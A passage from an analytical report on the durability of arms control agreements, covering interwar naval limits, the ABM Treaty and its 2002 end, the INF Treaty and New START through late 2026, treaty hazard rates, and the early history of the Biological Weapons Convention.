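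There is a similar dispute over whether the treaty left the American fleet too small. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, later wrote that Congress and the president, not the treaty, had held back naval building. American plans in 1936 support him, because they did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. The treaty limits could not have directly kept the fleet too small while it was still below them.

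Critics reply that the treaty slowed shipbuilding indirectly. Robert Kaufman, whose study Costlow cites, found that Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships because it expected later agreements to restrict or scrap them. The Royal Navy had similar difficulty asking for aircraft carriers while politicians were discussing further cuts. The prospect of further limits probably did slow building, but the Depression and public opposition to military spending also slowed it, and the three effects are hard to separate.

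The limits also affected the three navies differently. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, treaty limits and tight budgets pushed American admirals to improve their carriers and submarines and to plan operations without fortified island bases. By the same account, Britain relied too heavily on battleships and its Singapore base, while Japan concentrated on winning one decisive battle and neglected intelligence and defence against submarines.

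Japan may have lost the most when the limits ended. Katō Tomosaburō had defended the ratio as a way to keep stronger rivals "tied down", and Kaufman found that American building failed to keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. Once the United States began to rearm in earnest, Japan's advantage started to disappear. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and used this as an argument for attacking soon.

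## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 to 2002

In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their territory against each other's long-range nuclear missiles, because each expected the other to respond to a defence by building more missiles.

Suppose a country wants 200 of its warheads to get through in a war, and its rival builds a defence that stops half of any attack. The country can restore its position by building 200 more warheads. Both sides have spent a lot of money, and neither is safer. President Lyndon Johnson made a similar argument in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. He wrote that Congress and the public were pressing him both to build defences and to add missiles that could penetrate Soviet defences. He expected Kosygin to feel the same pressure, which would leave both countries with "colossal costs".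 *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on making arms control work, quotes the letter.

Missile defences also threatened deterrence, because a government that could block retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that many officials thought neither side would limit its missiles if the other had widespread defences against them. The two governments therefore signed the ABM Treaty together with an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers each had. *Foundation for the Future*, a later argument for the treaty, applies the same reasoning to cuts, saying that a country can safely keep fewer missiles if it has fewer defences to overcome.

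### What the treaty allowed

The treaty originally let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could have a radius of 150 km and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972). A protocol signed in July 1974 limited each country to one area. The protocol entered into force on 24 May 1976, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1977).

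The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but its system there ran only briefly and had been inactive since 1976, according to a US government fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994). For most of the treaty's life, the United States did not use even the defence it was allowed. This suggests that it gave up little at first by accepting the limits.

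Other rules made it harder to prepare a nationwide defence. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could detect an attack but would be less useful for directing interceptors over the interior. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to discuss compliance and other treaty questions.

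### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union broke the treaty's radar rule by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 1,000 miles inland. According to a June 1986 CIA report described in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning system, and planners put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport links.

A Soviet official acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in December 1986, but the government publicly claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to see the radar, and the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only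 dismantlement.

The Soviet government tried to get something in return for dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that Moscow had earlier demanded that the United States scrap radars in Greenland and England. A Soviet memo published by George Washington University discusses offering to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later proposed a similar deal, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Soviet leaders were evidently worried about an American withdrawal more than a decade before it happened.

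The United States refused to conclude another strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, President Ronald Reagan considered declaring a "material breach", which in treaty law can entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty. He left office in January 1989 without doing so. Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to remove the radar without conditions, and Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports that dismantling had begun by May 1990.

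If the radar counts as a serious breach, the treaty's compliance life was at most 13 years, less than half its legal life, because Reagan was citing the violation by October 1985. But compliance life does not capture the recovery that followed, in which the Soviet Union corrected the breach and the treaty lasted another 12 years after dismantling began.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. The treaty allowed research, but Article V banned the testing of space-based defences.

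The administration then looked for a more permissive reading of the treaty. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Supporters of a "broad interpretation" argued that Article V's ban on development and testing covered only these components. A document published by the Office of the Historian explains that this reading would let the United States test space-based weapons that relied on "other physical principles", such as lasers. Under the traditional, narrow interpretation, the ban applied to any technology.

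In *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), Reagan called the broad interpretation "fully justified" but ordered SDI to stay within the narrow one. He acknowledged that this made the research slower and more expensive. Congress also refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow interpretation.

The limits affected experiments. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complains that one SDI test, originally planned as an interception, had been "redesigned to miss". The treaty thus held back an administration that wanted to go further, but Congress also controlled the funding, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty's text alone. President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in July 1993.

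### The Soviet collapse and missiles in other countries

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, parts of its missile defence network were in several of the new countries. The Congressional Research Service lists two early-warning radars in Ukraine, one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and an interceptor test range in Kazakhstan. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, these sites would have broken its rules on where radars could be located and on keeping ABM systems within national territory.

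Some American opponents of the treaty argued that it no longer existed. Spring (1998), in *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements*, claimed that it had expired with the Soviet Union and that Clinton was following it only as a matter of policy. Clinton wanted to keep the treaty, and in September 1997 his administration signed an agreement naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as joint successors, sharing one defended area. He did not think the agreement needed the Senate's approval, but senators forced him to promise a vote by attaching a condition to an unrelated treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

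Missile programmes in other countries caused a different problem. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and allied forces in Saudi Arabia. American Patriot systems had limited success against them, and this increased interest in better theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies in a region.

The ABM Treaty did not limit theatre defences, but it barred both sides from giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them for that purpose. The text did not define the boundary between theatre and strategic defences. The two countries had counted some Soviet submarine missiles with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic, so a good theatre defence might also be able to stop a missile covered by the treaty.

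Negotiators tried to draw the line in demarcation agreements, also signed in September 1997. The treaty would not limit systems with interceptors slower than 3 km per second, as long as nobody tested them against missiles faster than 5 km per second or with ranges above 3,500 km. The same testing limits applied to systems with faster interceptors, and neither side could base those interceptors in space. But each government would still judge for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty, which left the hardest cases open to dispute.

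Some members of Congress thought the demarcation agreements allowed too much missile defence, while others thought they restricted American systems for the sake of an outdated treaty. The United States never ratified the agreements.

By the late 1990s the debate had moved to defending the United States itself. North Korea, Iran and Iraq were developing longer-range missiles, and Republicans in Congress were calling for a national missile defence by 2003. Clinton proposed changing the treaty to allow a limited system. *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (Boese, 2000) reports that Russia refused to negotiate the change, while senior Senate Republicans said the plans did not go far enough.

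### American withdrawal and Russia's response

In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave all four successor states notice of withdrawal. In the notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed, that other states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that several countries were developing long-range missiles. The notice included no accusation that Russia had violated the treaty, and Perkovich says that Russia was complying.

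Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September 2001, which showed that terrorists were willing to kill thousands of Americans. But the attackers used hijacked airliners, which missile defences could not have stopped.

The US withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz announced in an article that construction of interceptor silos would start in Alaska on 15 June. The article is reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002).

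Russia objected but did not treat the withdrawal as a crisis. President Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long had ways to overcome missile defences, in a statement circulated at the UN (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian*). Putin had turned down repeated American proposals to leave the treaty together. He now wanted a legal agreement to reduce each side's strategic warheads to between 1,500 and 2,200.

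The main legal consequence was the loss of START II, which had not yet entered into force and would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. The Russian parliament's April 2000 ratification law, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), listed American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START II. On 14 June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself obliged to refrain from actions that would undermine START II.

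Russia and the United States had already signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, in May 2002. It lowered the limit on deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but it had no verification rules and did not specify which weapons each side should cut. The two countries continued to reduce their arsenals, but under a looser agreement.

Wolfowitz was confident that the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia, and analysts still disagree about whether he was right. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that in 2018 Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo as responses to the end of the treaty. Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the withdrawal. The Carnegie Endowment also links American missile defences to China's development of new weapons.

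The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) replies that limits on American defences did not stop other countries from expanding their offensive forces. This view has some support, since both superpowers added missiles with multiple warheads in the 1970s while the ABM Treaty was in force.

The glider's timing is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because two years is a short time to develop such a weapon. Russia probably started before the United States left the treaty, though it may have done so in anticipation. The record does not fit a simple theory that limits on defences determine the number of missiles, but American missile defences plausibly gave Russia more reason to develop weapons that could evade them. The dispute is still relevant because President Donald Trump ordered work on a new national missile shield, "Golden Dome", in January 2025, as the Congressional Research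 Service notes.

### Why the United States left

Changes in technology only partly explain Bush's decision to leave the treaty. More countries had ballistic missiles, and his administration wanted to test sea-based and airborne defences that Article V banned. But by December 2004 the United States had only five interceptors in Alaska, and experts disputed whether the system worked. A deployment that small might have been possible under an amended treaty, without withdrawing.

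Leaving the treaty became less risky for the United States as its main rival weakened. After a decade of economic and military decline, Russia had little ability to punish the United States for withdrawing. Perkovich says many foreign observers concluded that the United States believed its power let it leave agreements without severe consequences. But Russia's weakness does not explain why the United States withdrew when it did, because the Soviet Union had collapsed ten years earlier.

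Domestic politics explains the timing better. Clinton and Bush faced much the same Russia and many of the same foreign missile programmes, yet Clinton tried to amend the treaty and Bush withdrew from it. In 1995, thirteen Republican senators told Clinton that a Cold War treaty should not be the cornerstone of American security policy. The Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* reports that a Heritage study group recommended overturning the treaty that same year. The September 11 attacks may have made withdrawal easier to defend, but the campaign for it had begun years earlier.

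### Three factors in US–Russian arms control

Scholars of US–Russian arms control often emphasise three influences on whether agreements succeed. The first is whether both governments keep their other disputes, including accusations of cheating, from disrupting arms control. The second is political support within the United States. The third is the spread of missile technology, through new weapons in the two countries' arsenals and missile programmes elsewhere. The table applies these factors to five episodes.

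| Episode | Protection from other disputes | US political support | Missile technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and interim agreement, 1972 | Talks survived American bombing in Vietnam | Strong in both parties | Each side accepted limits on both missiles and defences |
| SALT II, signed 1979, never in force | Relations worsened, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan | Reagan campaigned against it | Missiles with multiple warheads alarmed Americans |
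| START I, signed 1991 | The process survived the Soviet collapse | Strong in both parties | The United States scaled back SDI |
| START II, signed 1993, never in force | NATO expansion and the Kosovo war strained relations | Senate Republicans opposed much of Clinton's arms control policy | The two sides disagreed over missile defence |
| ABM withdrawal, 2001 to 2002 | Cooperation continued on warheads but not on defences | Republicans opposed the treaty, and Democrats had largely accepted national missile defence | North Korea, Iran and Iraq were developing missiles |

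Arms control became harder over the next two decades as Republican support for it declined, Russia broke more of its commitments, and American officials worried more about China. By 2021 the INF Treaty had ended and New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces.

The comparison suggests that agreements do best when all three conditions are favourable, but it cannot show that all three are necessary, since New START entered into force in 2011 despite strong Republican opposition and an unresolved dispute over missile defence. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of the conditions, because they influence one another. Missile programmes in North Korea and Iran, for example, strengthened the domestic case against the ABM Treaty.

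The account may also be circular. If the main evidence that governments protected an agreement is that it survived, their willingness to protect it does not explain its survival. The account covers politics in Washington in much more detail than politics in Moscow, and all its cases involve the same two rivals.

Even if the three factors are the right ones, they do not give a probability that a treaty will end in a particular year. In 1999 an observer could have seen that the ABM Treaty was in trouble, but whether it lasted the next few years depended partly on who won the 2000 American presidential election.

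## The INF Treaty and New START, 1987 to 2026

Besides limiting missile defences through the ABM Treaty, Washington and Moscow also agreed to limit the missiles themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned one class of missile from 1988 until 2019. A separate series of treaties limited long-range weapons. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

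### What the INF Treaty eliminated

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. In late 1979 NATO decided to offer talks while preparing to station 572 American missiles in Europe from December 1983. President Ronald Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up medium-range missiles altogether, according to a history of the negotiations that the Aerospace Corporation's Center for Space Policy and Strategy published with the treaty text. Soviet negotiators rejected the idea, and two years later they walked out of the talks. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the proposal and suggested eliminating shorter-range missiles too.

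The INF Treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, so both countries could still strike targets at those distances.

By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. According to the Acronym Institute, 846 were American and 1,846, more than twice as many, were Soviet. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s and 957 shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s, according to a US government fact sheet from International Information Programs.

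The treaty text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), describes how to destroy each type of missile. For the American Pershing II, crews had to burn or blow up the missile's stages, crush the remains and cut the launcher's chassis in two. But each side could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so the treaty eliminated missiles and launchers but not the nuclear material in the warheads.

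The INF Treaty also survived the Soviet collapse with less trouble than the ABM Treaty. The United States regarded twelve former Soviet republics as successors, and six of them had sites open to inspection. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took an active part in carrying out the treaty, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, agreed to a smaller role.

### Inspections until 2001

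The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, which they updated every six months. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the numbers. American teams carried out 115 inspections in the first 90 days, according to International Information Programs. Inspectors also watched missiles being destroyed and checked that bases had closed.

After the first round of inspections, each side could make 185 short-notice visits to current and former missile sites: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

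Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory in the other country. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in Russia, because the plant assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. Without inspectors at the gate, a banned missile could have passed for a legal one. Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing plant in Magna, Utah.

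Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding missiles from them. For up to three years, each side could also ask the other to open the roofs of shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to comply and had to leave the missiles on display until twelve hours after the request.

The Acronym Institute counts 1,391 inspections between 1988 and 2001, of which the United States made 851 and Russia 540. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* gives 440 for Russia, but 540 is the number that adds up to the total. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that monitoring stopped at midnight on 31 May 2001. After that, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk to check long-range missiles under START I.

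### The dispute over the 9M729

Washington accused Russia of developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia said it could fly only 480 km, just under the limit. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the furthest it could fly before running out of fuel, which an outsider could not measure by looking at the missile.

The United States accused Russia of exploiting a gap in the treaty's testing rules. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. He argued that Russia had combined the two kinds of test to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

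The treaty's body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met over the accusations in November 2016 and December 2017. The first meeting made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the second did not settle the matter. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers a launcher and a missile container, but American officials said that the missile's range could not be determined from a parked launcher.

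Russia made three accusations of its own:

- **Missile defence launchers.** The American site in Romania used a land version of a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version had never fired one and lacked the equipment to do so.
- **Target missiles.** The United States fired rockets with ranges similar to those of banned missiles to test its defences. The treaty allowed research rockets under certain conditions, which Washington said it had met.
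- **Armed drones.** The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Some armed drones arguably fit those words, though the United States said that an aircraft built to return to base is not a missile.

The treaty's text gives some support to Russia's charge about drones, and its charge about launchers looked stronger after the treaty ended. Sixteen days later, on 18 August 2019, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground-based launcher of the same family as the one in Romania, although the Pentagon said the setup differed. Still, none of Russia's three charges involved a new missile in service with army units, as the American charge did. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding in December 2018. The underlying intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot fully check it, but Russia's 9M729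 missile was probably a serious breach.

### American withdrawal and Russia's moratorium

China was never a party to the INF Treaty and built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had belonged to it. Russia had also complained about missiles in neighbouring countries. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other states to accept the same ban, but none did.

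President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, mentioning both Russia and China. In December his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. It gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

The formal notice cited Russia's violations, but China may have been another reason for the withdrawal. It was building missiles of the kind the treaty banned, which gave the United States more to gain from leaving. Still, American officials had raised the violation with Moscow for about five years before withdrawing, and they had considered lesser responses, including new sea-launched missiles to put pressure on Russia. This suggests that they were not simply looking for an excuse to leave. The Congressional Research Service notes that several analysts thought leaving arms control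 agreements might harm American security.

After the American announcement, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not deploy missiles of this class unless the United States did first. NATO rejected this moratorium because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Nobody could inspect these Russian forces, and the two sides disagreed about whether the 9M729 belonged to the class.

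In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for exercises and announced plans to station such weapons in Germany. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry blamed American deployments and said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, which had formally lasted six years.

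### From START I to New START

The 1972 interim agreement, known as SALT I, was the first agreement on long-range weapons. The table compares it with the later treaties that entered into force. The limits for START I and New START come from The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*.

| Agreement | In force | Limits for each side | On-site inspections |
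|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | October 1972 to October 1977 | Launchers frozen at roughly existing levels | None |
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 to February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 | None |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Yes, until 2020 |

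The warhead figures are not fully comparable. For example, New START counted each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry many more.

START I took more than three years to enter into force because the Soviet collapse left long-range weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. All three joined the treaty and gave up the weapons on their territory. The American and Russian arsenals shrank by about a third within several years, according to The Moscow Times, though the end of the Cold War had also reduced demand for the weapons.

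START I expired in December 2009, before its replacement was ready. The American inspectors left Votkinsk after more than twenty years there. For the next fourteen months, neither side could inspect the other's long-range forces. The Moscow Treaty was still in force, but its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, so there was no ceiling in the meantime. Both governments said they would continue to act in the spirit of START I. New START restored inspections in 2011.

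New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular data exchanges. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The five-year extension of February 2021 kept the limits in force but was the only one the treaty permitted.

In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it would not admit inspectors for the time being. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, though Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until it expired. The United States then stopped sharing some of its own data. If the suspension counts as the first serious breach, the treaty had a compliance life of 12 years out of a legal life of 15.

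Without inspections, American officials could no longer be sure that Russia was keeping to the limits. The State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2023. An excess that small would have made little military difference, but a few years earlier inspectors could have counted the warheads on individual missiles.

### Offers to keep the limits

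In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never turned it into an agreement.

In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed press reports that American and Russian officials had agreed to stay within its limits for six months. They doubted that this would restrain anyone much. Such an informal promise kept the numerical limits but left out the treaty's definitions and inspections, so each government could decide for itself which weapons counted.

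The United States could also exceed the old limits without building new missiles. It could load more warheads onto those it already had, or reopen the four launch tubes it had disabled on each missile submarine to comply with the treaty. Lewis believes the navy could reopen the tubes fairly easily. Russia would struggle to detect the extra warheads, because a submarine looks the same from outside however many it carries.

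The reported understanding seems to have come to nothing. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026) said that Trump had turned down Putin's offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had instead called for a new era of arms control that included China. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that there was still no dialogue six months after the treaty expired and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

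Some smaller arrangements survive. In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow would keep agreements on ballistic missile launches and large nuclear exercises, as Куницына reported in *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*. Hotlines between Moscow and Washington also still work. These measures make an accidental war less likely, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

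### Talks in late 2026

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

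The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Less than two months earlier the Kremlin had said that talks should have started "yesterday". Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov was a little more positive on 25 November, saying the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects discussed in Shenzhen, possibly including nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

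Getting China to join is the main obstacle to the treaty Trump wants. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. An equal limit set at today's American level would not restrain China, while one set at China's level would require the United States and Russia to scrap most of their weapons. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, and said this would be hard for him.

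China normally refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat that condition. This omission is weak evidence that China's policy has changed. Any binding limit is probably years away, because negotiations have not started and the Kremlin expects them to be slow.

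### Verification and exit

The INF Treaty's inspections worked well for their main purpose, confirming that both sides destroyed the missiles they had declared. They may also have deterred cheating. According to the United States, Russia was working on the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s, a few years after the inspections ended.

But the timing does not prove that inspections would have stopped the missile. Inspectors could visit only sites on the agreed lists, and the permanent monitors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles, so Russia could have developed a cruise missile elsewhere. It also had more reason to want one by then, because countries near its borders were building missiles that it could not match on land under the treaty. Continued inspections would have made cheating riskier, but perhaps not impossible.

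American intelligence detected the 9M729 missile, which allowed Washington to confront Moscow, persuade its allies and prepare a response. But Russia kept the missile and continued to deny the breach. The Soviet Union had earlier dismantled its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it stood to gain a new strategic treaty by doing so. By 2018 Washington had no comparable incentive to offer.

Good detection of violations can even shorten the time a treaty stays in force. If the United States had never discovered the 9M729, it would have had a weaker case for leaving, and the INF Treaty might have lasted longer without protecting anyone from the missile. A treaty with weak verification may therefore look more durable than one with strong verification because its breaches stay hidden.

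New START failed in a different way, with inspections stopping first and the promise to respect the limits lasting until the treaty's final day. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its text allowed no further extension and the two governments had not negotiated a successor. More verification could not have prevented this, because inspections help a government check whether its rival is obeying a treaty but do not make either government want to renew it.

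### One chain or several treaties

These agreements look short-lived when counted separately, partly because a treaty counts as ended when another replaces it. They can also be counted as one series, which ends only when none of its treaties is in force.

Lewis says February 2026 was the first time since 1972 that the United States had no bilateral arms limitation with Moscow. According to Lewis, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, objects that there was an earlier gap, because SALT I expired and SALT II never entered into force. Lewis accepts the point about SALT but thinks the ABM Treaty fills the gap.

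The hazard rate depends heavily on which agreements are counted. The table covers the four agreements on long-range weapons and the ABM and INF treaties.

| What is counted | Periods in force | Total years | Endings | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six treaties separately | Various, with overlaps | 103.6 | 6 | 5.8% a year |
| Any treaty limiting long-range weapons | 1972 to 1977 and 1994 to 2026 | 36.2 | 2 | 5.5% a year |
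| Any of the six treaties | 1972 to 2026 | 53.3 | 1 | 1.9% a year |

The lowest rate depends on treating limits on different weapons as interchangeable. Between 1977 and 1988, the only one of the six treaties in force was the ABM Treaty, which did not limit warheads. For someone worried about the size of the nuclear arsenals, the relevant gap is therefore 17 years, from the end of SALT I to the start of START I.

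Both governments still showed some restraint in those years. They said in 1977 that they would continue to respect SALT I, and they later broadly observed SALT II without ratifying it. Reagan abandoned the SALT limits in 1986, so informal restraint lasted about nine years after SALT I expired, much longer than the six months reportedly agreed in 2026. But either side can drop such a promise overnight, so it is not a restraint treaty, and counting it as one would make treaties look more durable than they are.

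Counting each treaty separately has a different problem, because the six cases are not independent. The same two governments signed all of them, and one collapse in relations can damage several agreements at once. Treating the treaties as one chain avoids counting the same rivalry six times, but the hazard rate is then based on a single ending.

Counting each treaty separately is more useful for a forecast about a particular treaty, because it includes the risk that nobody agrees on a replacement. Counting successive treaties as one chain is better for estimating how long two rivals will keep accepting limits of some kind. Only two of the six treaties, START I and the Moscow Treaty, were followed by another binding treaty on the same weapons. New START replaced both.

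## The Biological Weapons Convention since 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has outlasted every missile treaty between Washington and Moscow, even though its parties have no right to inspect one another. It has also had a larger known breach than any of those treaties. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for keeping the convention's official records, was already expanding a secret biological weapons programme when the convention entered into force in March 1975.

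### A ban based on purpose

Article I forbids parties to develop, make, keep or obtain biological agents or toxins in types and amounts that serve no medical, protective or other peaceful purpose. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. Parties had nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use, according to the U.S. Department of State's text, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

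Specialists call this wording a general-purpose criterion because it bans materials by their intended purpose. The drafters did not list forbidden organisms, so the ban also covers any that scientists have discovered or created since 1972.

The same material can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, which makes violations harder to identify. Under the INF Treaty, finding a banned missile was enough to establish a violation, but someone who finds a dangerous microbe in a laboratory still has to work out why it is there and whether the amount is reasonable. The convention gives no figure for a reasonable amount. Defensive research is also legal, and from outside it can look much like weapons research.

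A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate. But the Soviet Union, like the council's four other permanent members, could veto an investigation of itself. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the council rejected it.

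These arrangements were clearly weak from the beginning. The UN General Assembly endorsed the convention by 110 votes to none in December 1971, but France abstained, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate. China called the convention a "sham" and objected that it left out chemical weapons. Both countries joined in 1984.

### The American decision of 1969

The United States decided to give up biological weapons before the negotiations produced a treaty. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare and limited American work to defences such as immunisation. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970.

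Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says the weapons programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when Nixon renounced it. The United States spent the next three years destroying its stockpile. Nixon's main public argument was that the weapons' effects were unpredictable. The United States also had nuclear weapons, which were a more dependable deterrent, and some advisers feared that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A case study summarised by the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a combination of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

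The government had also never settled what the weapons were for. A staff summary for the National Security Council, written during the review that led to Nixon's decision, said the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological warfare.

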